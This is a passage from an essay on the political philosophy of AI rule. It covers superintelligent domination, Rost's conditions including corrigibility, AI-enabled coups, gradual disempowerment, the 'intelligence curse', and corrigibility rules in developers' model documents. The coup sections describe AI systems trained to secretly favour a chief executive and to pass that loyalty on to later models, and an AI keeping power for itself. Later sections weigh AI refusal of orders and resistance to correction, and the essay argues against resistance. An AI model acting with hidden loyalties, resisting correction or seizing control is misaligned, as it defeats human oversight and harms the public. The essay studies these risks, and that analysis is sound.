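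On Hobbes's own theory, an AI system that nobody could resist would have a right to rule from its power alone. It would not need a covenant or have to make anyone's life better, so the argument from welfare would no longer matter. That is a good reason to reject this part of his theory, since it gives the AI ruler no better right than a mugger has over a victim who cannot escape.

### Becoming a machine's pets

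In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of future computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many researchers have since tried to work out how to make a superintelligent system friendly, so that it would always care about people. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that solving this problem would still leave people enslaved. He relied on Pettit's view of domination, but used the example of a pet instead of the slave of a kind master. A dog is still under its owner's power even if the owner is kind and lets it run all over the house.

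Sparrow considered a system that would ask people what they wanted and then do it, and he accepted that AI can be a useful tool in this way. But he thought that power is compatible with freedom only if those who hold it must listen to people's reasons, and people can stop them when the reasons fail to persuade. People can overthrow a government as a last resort, but they would not have that option if a superintelligent system could defeat every attempt to limit its power.

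Sparrow's hardest case is an AI system built never to want to harm anyone. He thought people would still live at its mercy if it could harm them should it ever want to, even if it never will. They could be free if its design made wanting to harm them impossible. But he doubted whether such a system would count as an agent, and whether people could impose this limit on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives would also bring back the earlier danger, because its permanent idea of what is good for people might be wrong.

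The two versions would look the same to the people living under them. Neither would harm anyone, and perhaps nobody could tell which one was in place. Carter and Kramer would therefore say that even the first version takes away almost no freedom, if harm really is that unlikely. Pettit's defenders can reply that an assurance nobody can check is worth very little.

The philosopher Morgan Luck replied to Sparrow in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), arguing that being dominated by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad. The comparison with God is useful because many religious people believe that God could do anything to them, and few of them feel like slaves. But they usually believe that God is perfectly good by nature, and nobody has comparable grounds for trusting a machine that a company built.

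Kolodny's theory has the odd consequence that people ruled by a machine would not be its inferiors, however much they resembled its pets, because the machine is not a human being. A follower of Kolodny could accept this and say that the machine is more like the weather than like a master, but the machine, unlike the weather, would issue orders and punish disobedience.

Sparrow concluded that if superintelligence is a real prospect, people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. But he allowed that there might be circumstances in which they should agree to become an AI's pets. Such circumstances might arise if someone invented Bostrom's "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and only a machine could prevent that.

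### Six conditions for an AI authority

Tony Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, tests a much more modest proposal than absolute rule. A single superintelligent system has authority over one limited matter, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. Human institutions keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the system's role, and must renew it periodically. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, and asks whether it could meet six conditions, each of which he considers necessary.

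| Condition | What it requires | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the reasons for its decisions | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | It must explain itself and face sanctions | Failure that better technology might fix |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Failure that better technology might fix, though this is disputed |
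| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its decisions | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It handles only what lower levels of government cannot | Structural failure that institutions might repair |
| Resilience | Government still works if the system fails | Structural failure that institutions might repair |

Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the gap in ability, however people build the system. Subsidiarity fails because a system that does its first job well will keep getting more work. Legislatures will hand over new tasks, emergencies will push it beyond its mandate, and the boundaries between tasks are vague. Rost thinks independent reviewers could enforce the limits. Resilience fails because everything depends on one system, and several systems that check one another might solve this. Both repairs would divide power, so a defender of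 absolute authority could not use them.

Rost sees no such repair for legitimacy. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime, although its developer kept its workings secret. Publishing the workings would have solved that problem, but publication would not help if people could not follow a system's reasoning even with every step in front of them. Rost expects this of a system whose whole advantage is that it can think in ways people cannot. Non-domination fails for a similar reason, because a legal right to overrule the system means little if people can't tell when to use that right or can't make the system obey.

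This also weakens the other checks. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still see whether prices are stable and replace its governors. Suppose each of three checks misses one bad decision in five. If they work independently, all three miss only one in 125. Under a superintelligent authority, Rost argues, the checks depend on the same ability to understand what the system is doing. When that ability fails, all three miss the same bad decisions, so one in five gets through.

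An obvious objection is that Rost took his conditions from theories in which people's control over their government has value, so a system that nobody can understand was bound to fail them. He replies that existing institutions vary in how well they meet the conditions, and that central banks largely meet the one about accountability. This shows that the conditions distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superintelligent system could ever have met them. A defender of the welfare premise could drop non-domination and judge the system by its results.

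### Judging the ruler's record

Raz's test is whether obeying the system would help people do what they already have reason to do. People can apply this test without understanding the system's reasoning, just as a patient need not understand her surgeon's, as long as they can compare the system's record with what would have happened otherwise. Rost's most important argument is that people may not be able to judge the results either.

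A superintelligent ruler would change so much that nobody could say how people would have fared without it. It could also predict which figures people would use to judge it, and influence those figures. If people judged it by surveys of how contented they were, it could improve their lives or persuade them to expect less, and the survey results might be the same. Rost adds that the system might be the only one able to tell whether the figures still measured what people cared about. If so, people would have to rely on the ruler's own assessment of how well it was ruling.

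Raz's test is very hard to apply to a highly capable AI system, though that does not make the test false. A machine might help people act on their reasons without anyone being able to know that it did. If authorities must be knowable, as Raz wrote, that machine would have no authority over those people. Rost reads Raz as requiring people to be able to assess an authority's performance. If Raz's test did not require this, the machine might have authority that nobody had good grounds to recognise, and a harmful machine could claim the same authority just as convincingly.

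The system's performance is easier to check on some tasks than on others. People can count plane crashes and infant deaths without its help. They could also let it run hospitals in a randomly chosen half of a country's districts and compare the results with those in the other half, as long as people independent of the system collected the figures. By Raz's test, an AI system might therefore have legitimate authority over air traffic but not over how much liberty people should give up for safety, which would leave its authority far from absolute.

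### What a people could no longer achieve

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to rule by those who know best do not apply to an AI ruler that is more likely to make correct decisions than any person or group. One is that knowledgeable people may share some bias, an objection that *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?* also describes. A machine has no class or family to favour. It might learn prejudices from its training data, but that would be a reason to doubt that it decides better.

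Donahue's own objection is that rule by the best decision-maker gives a people, as opposed to its individual members, too little opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. Suppose two countries abolish slavery. In one, citizens campaign for thirty years, change their neighbours' minds and finally win a vote. In the other, an AI ruler abolishes it on its first day. Both countries end up with the same law, but only the people of the first can look back on abolition as something they did.

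This objection differs from Mill's complaint that despotism makes people passive. The AI's subjects might be thoughtful and generous in their private lives, but they would still have achieved nothing together as a people. The objection also applies even if the machine never makes a mistake, unlike most objections based on welfare.

But the enslaved people in the first country waited thirty years for that achievement. They would have had strong reason to prefer the machine, and it would be hard to justify the wait to them by saying that their neighbours needed time to improve. Donahue's objection is much more persuasive when nobody suffers badly from the delay, as when a town is deciding what to do with its common land. A people might also count the decision to install a wise ruler as its own achievement, although it could make that decision only once.

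### Lending authority to AI systems

Donahue thinks his objection offers guidance on how to use digital technology in politics, however good the technology becomes at finding correct decisions. AI systems could advise while people decide. The Wisconsin court let COMPAS inform a sentence but not determine it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) similarly recommends using AI to help people understand what they collectively think, without making its conclusions binding. It warns that once people regard a judgement as superintelligent, nobody will feel qualified to resist it. A judge who had seen the software be right a thousand times might stop checking it, and the software would then in effect be deciding the sentence.

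People could also give a system real authority over one task for a fixed period. A city might let it run the reservoirs for two years, after which the mandate would end unless the council renewed it. The city would have to keep engineers who could run the reservoirs themselves, because otherwise the council could not safely refuse to renew the mandate. The Roman dictator Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days, but Rost points out that he lived among people who expected him to resign and could make him regret staying. The council would need similar power over the system, such as a way to disconnect it that it could not block.

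A less capable system may therefore be the better choice. In a made-up example covering fifty years, a weaker system improves on human government by 3 units a year and a stronger one by 6. Each has a one-in-ten chance of having bad aims, in which case it does 50 units of harm a year until people remove it. People try to remove it after two years, and succeed 95 per cent of the time with the weaker system but only 20 per cent with the stronger one. If they fail, it stays for the full fifty years. The weaker system's average benefit is 0.9 × 150 − 0.1 × (0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 2,500), or 113 units. The stronger system's is 68, even though it brings twice the improvement when its aims are good.

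A Hobbesian will say that a council would debate too slowly to stop a "black ball", Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks the warning might be only hours or days, and for some dangers this is a good argument for letting a machine act first. But the machine would not need much authority to do so. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. An AI system could check every order and hold suspicious ones for two days while a human panel reviewed them, so a mistaken hold would only delay a laboratory's DNA by two days.

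## Unchecked human command of a highly capable AI system

A two-day hold on suspicious DNA orders protects people only if those who control the AI system want it to. A government that ran both the system and the review panel could let its own orders through. If a highly capable AI system reliably obeyed its controllers, the rulers would be those controllers, who might be one person, one company or one state. They could have more power than any king ever had. To justify their position by welfare, a defender of Hobbes would have to show that everyone else fares better when nobody can overrule the controllers.

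### The case for a single commander

The usual argument for putting one group in charge is that rivals neglect safety. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a careful and well-intentioned project came close to building a highly capable system before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

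Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each have a powerful new AI system. Releasing it now carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and a year of testing would cut this to 2 per cent. A company that tests while its rival releases loses its customers, and the public still faces the rival's untested system. If each expects the other to release now, both do, and the chance of at least one disaster is 19 per cent. A company with no rival could finish testing and reduce the chance to 2 per cent. It could then share the gains, as OpenAI promised when it said it would use its influence "for the benefit of all".

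The companies are in much the same position as the two farmers and need a similar remedy. If a regulator made both companies test for a year, the chance of a disaster would be about 4 per cent. The regulator would have to enforce the delay, but could do so without owning the systems or deciding what to use them for.

Believing in a single commander can also make the race worse, because people then compete to become that commander. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes a developer who expects the first highly capable system to become a singleton, with no rivals left, and so tries to build it first, "compromising on safety only as much as is required to win". Rival developers can reason the same way, and none can easily tell how far ahead the others are.

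Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined a national version of the proposal in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Merging the western companies would stop them from racing each other, but Hadshar and Davidson thought it might provoke China to hold the United States back, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause at the crucial time, even with a bigger lead. They found it very unclear whether the merger would be good overall, and tentatively guessed that it would be bad because it would concentrate power.

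In 2017, when OpenAI still had little to control, two of its founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, made a similar point to Elon Musk, who wanted to run the company. They wrote that they shared his fear of a rival setting up an AI dictatorship, and so thought it a bad idea to create "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". *AI centralization and the One Ring* also raises the concern that power corrupts, and suggests that having several projects could remove much of the danger. If one company's system helped a president rig an election, another's could help journalists find the evidence.

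However, several holders might not check one another. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88 per cent of the language-model services that businesses build into their own software. Three companies can collude more easily than thirty, and one government might be able to control all three. Spreading the systems more widely is also dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises the question of whether anyone could then monitor them effectively, and concludes that neither concentrating nor spreading them is automatically safe. A country could try to combine the two approaches by letting one closely monitored project do the most expensive stage of training. The project would be forbidden to sell anything, and competing companies would make products from the result.

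### Soldiers and officials

Hobbes's king has no rival at home, but he depends on other people to carry his guns, collect his taxes and grow his food, so he can't risk turning them all against him. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that highly capable AI could remove this restraint and let a handful of people seize power, even in an established democracy.

They described several ways it might happen. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. A company's chief executive could have a system trained to serve its users well while secretly favouring him, and it might pass this loyalty on to later systems it helped build. Or a few insiders could keep the best system for themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers while nobody else had anything comparable.

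In August 1991, Soviet officials tried to seize power and sent tanks into Moscow. The commanders of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Refusal does not always work. When the Chinese government ordered troops into Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army there. Other officers led it instead, and a military court sent him to prison. But a ruler who relies on people always faces some risk that too many will refuse at once, and an army of machines built to obey every order would remove that risk.

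The plotters of such a coup would take a large risk themselves. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter pointed out that they would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. An AI with its own aims could then keep the power. This risk might make a cautious plotter hesitate, but it should not reassure anyone else.

Replacing an army would take robots as well as clever software, so it may be a long way off. But rulers can use much simpler systems to control people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems under different kinds of government and found that features that help authoritarian control, such as combining large amounts of personal data in one place, did not depend on the type of government. The systems did not have to be especially accurate or advanced either.

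### Losing influence without a coup

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also lose control without anyone seizing it. In their scenario, companies replace workers with cheaper AI job by job, so people earn less and have less influence as workers and customers. AI systems produce more and more of what people read and watch. Ideas that harm people once tended to die out because societies needed healthy workers, but they could spread more freely in an economy that did not need human workers. As the state stops depending on its citizens' work and taxes, it has less reason to listen to them. Each change makes the others harder to resist, since people who live on state payments cannot pressure the state by going on strike.

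Rob Wiblin, who interviewed one of the paper's authors, objected that if people own all the AI systems, the profits still go to people. Davidson developed this objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepted that wages would disappear, but thought that the owners of capital would receive the income instead. He added that the heads of the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were losing control, and that these leaders are few enough to agree on a response. He concluded that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either involve AI systems that do not do what people want or end with a small group holding power over everyone else.

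It is bad for most people when a small group has power over everyone else. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "disenfranchisement" to mean the human species losing its influence over how civilisation develops. If one person commanded all the machines, humanity would not be disenfranchised in this sense, because a human would still be deciding. But everyone else would have no say, and they could also suffer domination and what Bales calls incapacitation, being unable to build a decent life.

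Even the few at the top might end up with only formal power. British tax collectors still work in the king's name, although he has no say in what they collect or how the government spends it. The owner of a company could similarly sign whatever her AI managers put in front of her. The comparison is imperfect because English kings lost their powers through open conflict. Parliament had one beheaded, and a revolution drove out another.

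Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts such as Kulveit's more broadly for including only the feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out the people who organise against it. He thinks the expectation of highly capable AI could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives. This makes a quiet slide into powerlessness less likely, but a Hobbesian would still be alarmed, because the resistance could turn into civil war.

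### What oil states suggest

Some rulers already need little work from their subjects. A state that lives on oil can hire a few thousand engineers and ignore everyone else. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) predicts that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will have the same incentives. They will not profit from educating people whose work they no longer need, so they will stop investing in them. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out and oil states still need some workers.

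The record of oil states is more mixed than this suggests. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which makes the same comparison, claims that most people in states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is hard to believe of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Drago and Laine themselves contrast Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, the number of children who died young fell from 159 per 1,000 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea's rate fell much more slowly, from 263 to 109.

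The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to fear. Oil-rich rulers neglect their people unless they face a serious threat of revolt, in which case they try to buy the people off. Oman's sultan faced a rebellion when he took power in 1970. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from a ruler with highly capable AI, who could spot plots early and put down revolts with drones. He could also withdraw the benefits once the danger had passed.

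Norway has the best record among oil-rich countries. It gets about 30 per cent of its government revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund. But it was a stable democracy with honest officials and working courts before it found any oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. If AI wealth works the same way, countries would do better to have limits on their rulers before it arrives.

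Critics dispute the comparison between AI and oil. In an online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, one reader doubted that the resource curse explains the fortunes of Norway and Congo. Drago and Laine replied with work by the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who thinks that economies and institutions shape each other, so neither alone explains the result. *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse* (Frankel, 2026) rejects a different claim, that oil and gas production necessarily crowds out manufacturing, so its evidence does not count against Drago and Laine. AI also differs from oil because an oil field keeps its value while its owner does nothing, whereas a company that stops improving its AI system may soon lose its customers to a better one. The comparison therefore fits a ruler with no competitors much better than it fits one company among many.

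### The tax example with machines

The absolute ruler in the earlier tax example took 25 from his subjects each year. Suppose he also owns machines that bring him 0, 25 or 475 a year. The last column shows his expected loss, counting only one year's revenue, from anything that makes his overthrow 1 percentage point more likely.

| Revenue from machines | Total revenue | Share that depends on subjects | Cost of a 1-point higher risk of overthrow |
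|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 100% | 0.25 |
| 25 | 50 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 475 | 500 | 5% | 5 |

The falling share alone does not make him neglect his subjects. If schools cost him 2 and increase the taxes he collects from his subjects by 5, he gains 3 by building them, however much he gets from his machines. His choice can change if educated people are also slightly better at organising against him. If the schools make his overthrow 1 percentage point more likely, he still gains by building them when his machines bring in nothing or 25. When the machines bring in 475, his expected loss from the added risk is greater than the 3 he would gain, so he leaves his subjects uneducated.

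A ruler's fear of revolt can also benefit his subjects. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that angry subjects will overthrow him, and hospitals costing 10 would calm them. A ruler with 500 builds the hospitals because they spare him an expected loss of 50. A ruler with 25 does not, because they would spare him only 2.5. Oman fits this pattern. But if robot guards costing 5 would remove the same danger, the rich ruler buys the guards instead of building the hospitals.

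A state does not automatically grow rich from machines that other people own. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the countries of the European Union and finds that automation can strain public budgets even as the economy grows, because it moves income from labour to capital, which these countries tax more lightly. If foreigners own the new machines, the state collects even less. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), ordinary corporate tax eventually captures almost none of the income from AI, while a levy on AI revenue captures much more. The 475 is therefore most plausible for a ruler who owns the machines or can tax their revenue directly. *Position* argues that governments should introduce such a tax before they lose their reason to care about citizens.

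### A ruler with nothing to fear

Security could also make an absolute ruler treat his subjects better. In the earlier horizon example, he seized their wealth of 200 if he expected to rule for less than eight years, because taxing it brought in only 25 a year. If AI guards raised his chance of keeping power each year to 99 per cent, he could expect to rule for a hundred years. Taxing would then be worth 2,500 to him, so he would have no reason to plunder. He would also have less reason to kehis country poor. In Debs's model, the dictator wastes resources and moves his officials around because a successful minister might replace him. An AI official incapable of ambition would not pose that threat.

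This is probably the best argument that absolute rule would improve with AI, but it works only while the subjects are the most profitable users of what they own. Suppose they own farmland, and the ruler could make 40 a year from it with machines. Over a hundred years he would get 4,000 by using machines on the land and 2,500 by taxing the farmers, so a patient ruler would evict them. He may care about them for their own sake, but then they depend on his kindness, as Kant's and Pettit's subjects do.

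### Accepting correction and refusing orders

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that no emperor had ever held a programmer's "absolute authority" or commanded "such unswervingly dutiful actors or troops". Kolt (2026) quotes the passage in *Superintelligence and Law* and thinks it held true until recently, when AI systems began to pursue complicated goals by themselves. The companies that train these systems now face the practical question of whether the systems should keep obeying.

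The main argument that AI systems should defer to people is that nobody can yet verify the systems' judgement. Suppose the world loses 5 units of welfare when a system with good judgement defers to people who are mistaken, and 1,000 when a system with bad aims resists correction. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a system's aims are bad, the expected loss is 100 from resisting and 4.5 from deferring. Deferring remains the better policy until people can be more than about 99.5 per cent sure that the system's aims are good. A well-meaning system could accept this reasoning too, because it might be wrong about itself.

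The same argument applies to whoever commands the system. Nobody can verify the aims of a president or a chief executive either, and a person commanding such a system could do as much harm as the system itself. If unverified judgement is a good reason for the machine to accept correction, it is also a good reason for its commander to do so.

Accepting correction is different from obeying every order. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd, hands over his rifle and waits for his court martial has disobeyed, but he has not tried to stop his superiors from arresting or replacing him. An AI system could similarly refuse to help with a coup and still let people switch it off, inspect it or retrain it. Hobbes would give it no right to refuse. He let subjects refuse dangerous orders mainly because they submit in order to stay alive, and a machine does not submit for that reason.

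Anthropic adopted this distinction in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document it uses to train its Claude models. Claude may disagree with Anthropic and refuse seriously unethical tasks as a "conscientious objector", but it should not lie, sabotage its work, escape or resist being shut down to get its way. This holds even if Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen it or is training it without authority, though it should then stop helping. The constitution observes that people who seized power in the past needed "many human hands", and it asks Claude to refuse to be one of them, even if Anthropic asks. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is on a short list of things Claude should never do.

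OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) leaves less to the model's judgement. It sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of businesses that build on its models, then the user's. It says the model should not pursue aims such as avoiding shutdown, or appoint itself an enforcer of law or morality. But it also prohibits some uses no matter who asks, including mass surveillance and persecution. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) considers the risk that a model might interfere with people's ability to direct it or shut it down. But it is a plan for testing models and deciding on precautions, and does not tell models which orders to refuse.

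A system that follows such rules would have to decide who is seizing power illegitimately. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to consider whether someone seeking power uses fair methods, answers to courts or elections, and acts openly. These are sensible questions, but answering them takes judgement that nobody can yet verify. In a real emergency, a system might mistake a lawful government's orders for a coup and refuse them. Kolt discusses a proposal to design AI systems to follow the law, which would leave less to their judgement. But a ruler who controls the legislature can change the law, as Singapore's government did when its judges claimed the power to review detentions.

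If an AI system accepts retraining, a commander whose orders it refuses can have it retrained until it complies. Anthropic's constitution covers only the company's main, widely available models, so some specialised ones fall outside it. Refusal can therefore restrain a company's customers much better than it can restrain the company. It would restrain the company's leaders only if other people had to approve changes to the training and could check their effects.

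A commander might benefit from an AI system's refusals if he could not remove them alone. The absolute ruler who wanted a merchant to build a mill failed because nobody could stop him from seizing it afterwards. A system that would refuse to seize the mill, and that he could not retrain by himself, would make it believable when he promised not to take it, but only by ending his absolute authority.

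Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, objects that AI companies write these constitutions without public authorisation. He argues that people may not accept a power as rightful even if it performs well. Social media companies made it far easier to publish, yet people still asked why a few firms should set the rules for what everyone could say. Abiri recommends that recognised public institutions make the important rules, explain them in terms people understand, and let people challenge decisions before an impartial reviewer.

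### Checks on developers in October 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who give warnings. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Kolt notes that both laws refer to the risk of a model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A model that secretly favours its company's chief executive might do none of these until it was too late. The European Union's AI Act goes beyond publication by obliging developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

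The newest American checks are voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

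A company's board can be a weaker check than its formal powers suggest. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the right to remove him, but the company could not work without its researchers, and they wanted him back. If AI systems came to do most of that research, the staff could no longer exert this pressure by threatening to leave. That might have helped the board in 2023, but it would also leave employees unable to stop a chief executive whom the board would not restrain.

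On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Such an official might discover that a company's leaders were misusing their best system. But he answers to the president, so he would be a poor safeguard against a president who wanted sole command of it. Congress and the courts could still oppose such a president, as long as the people who carry out his orders were willing to obey them rather than him.
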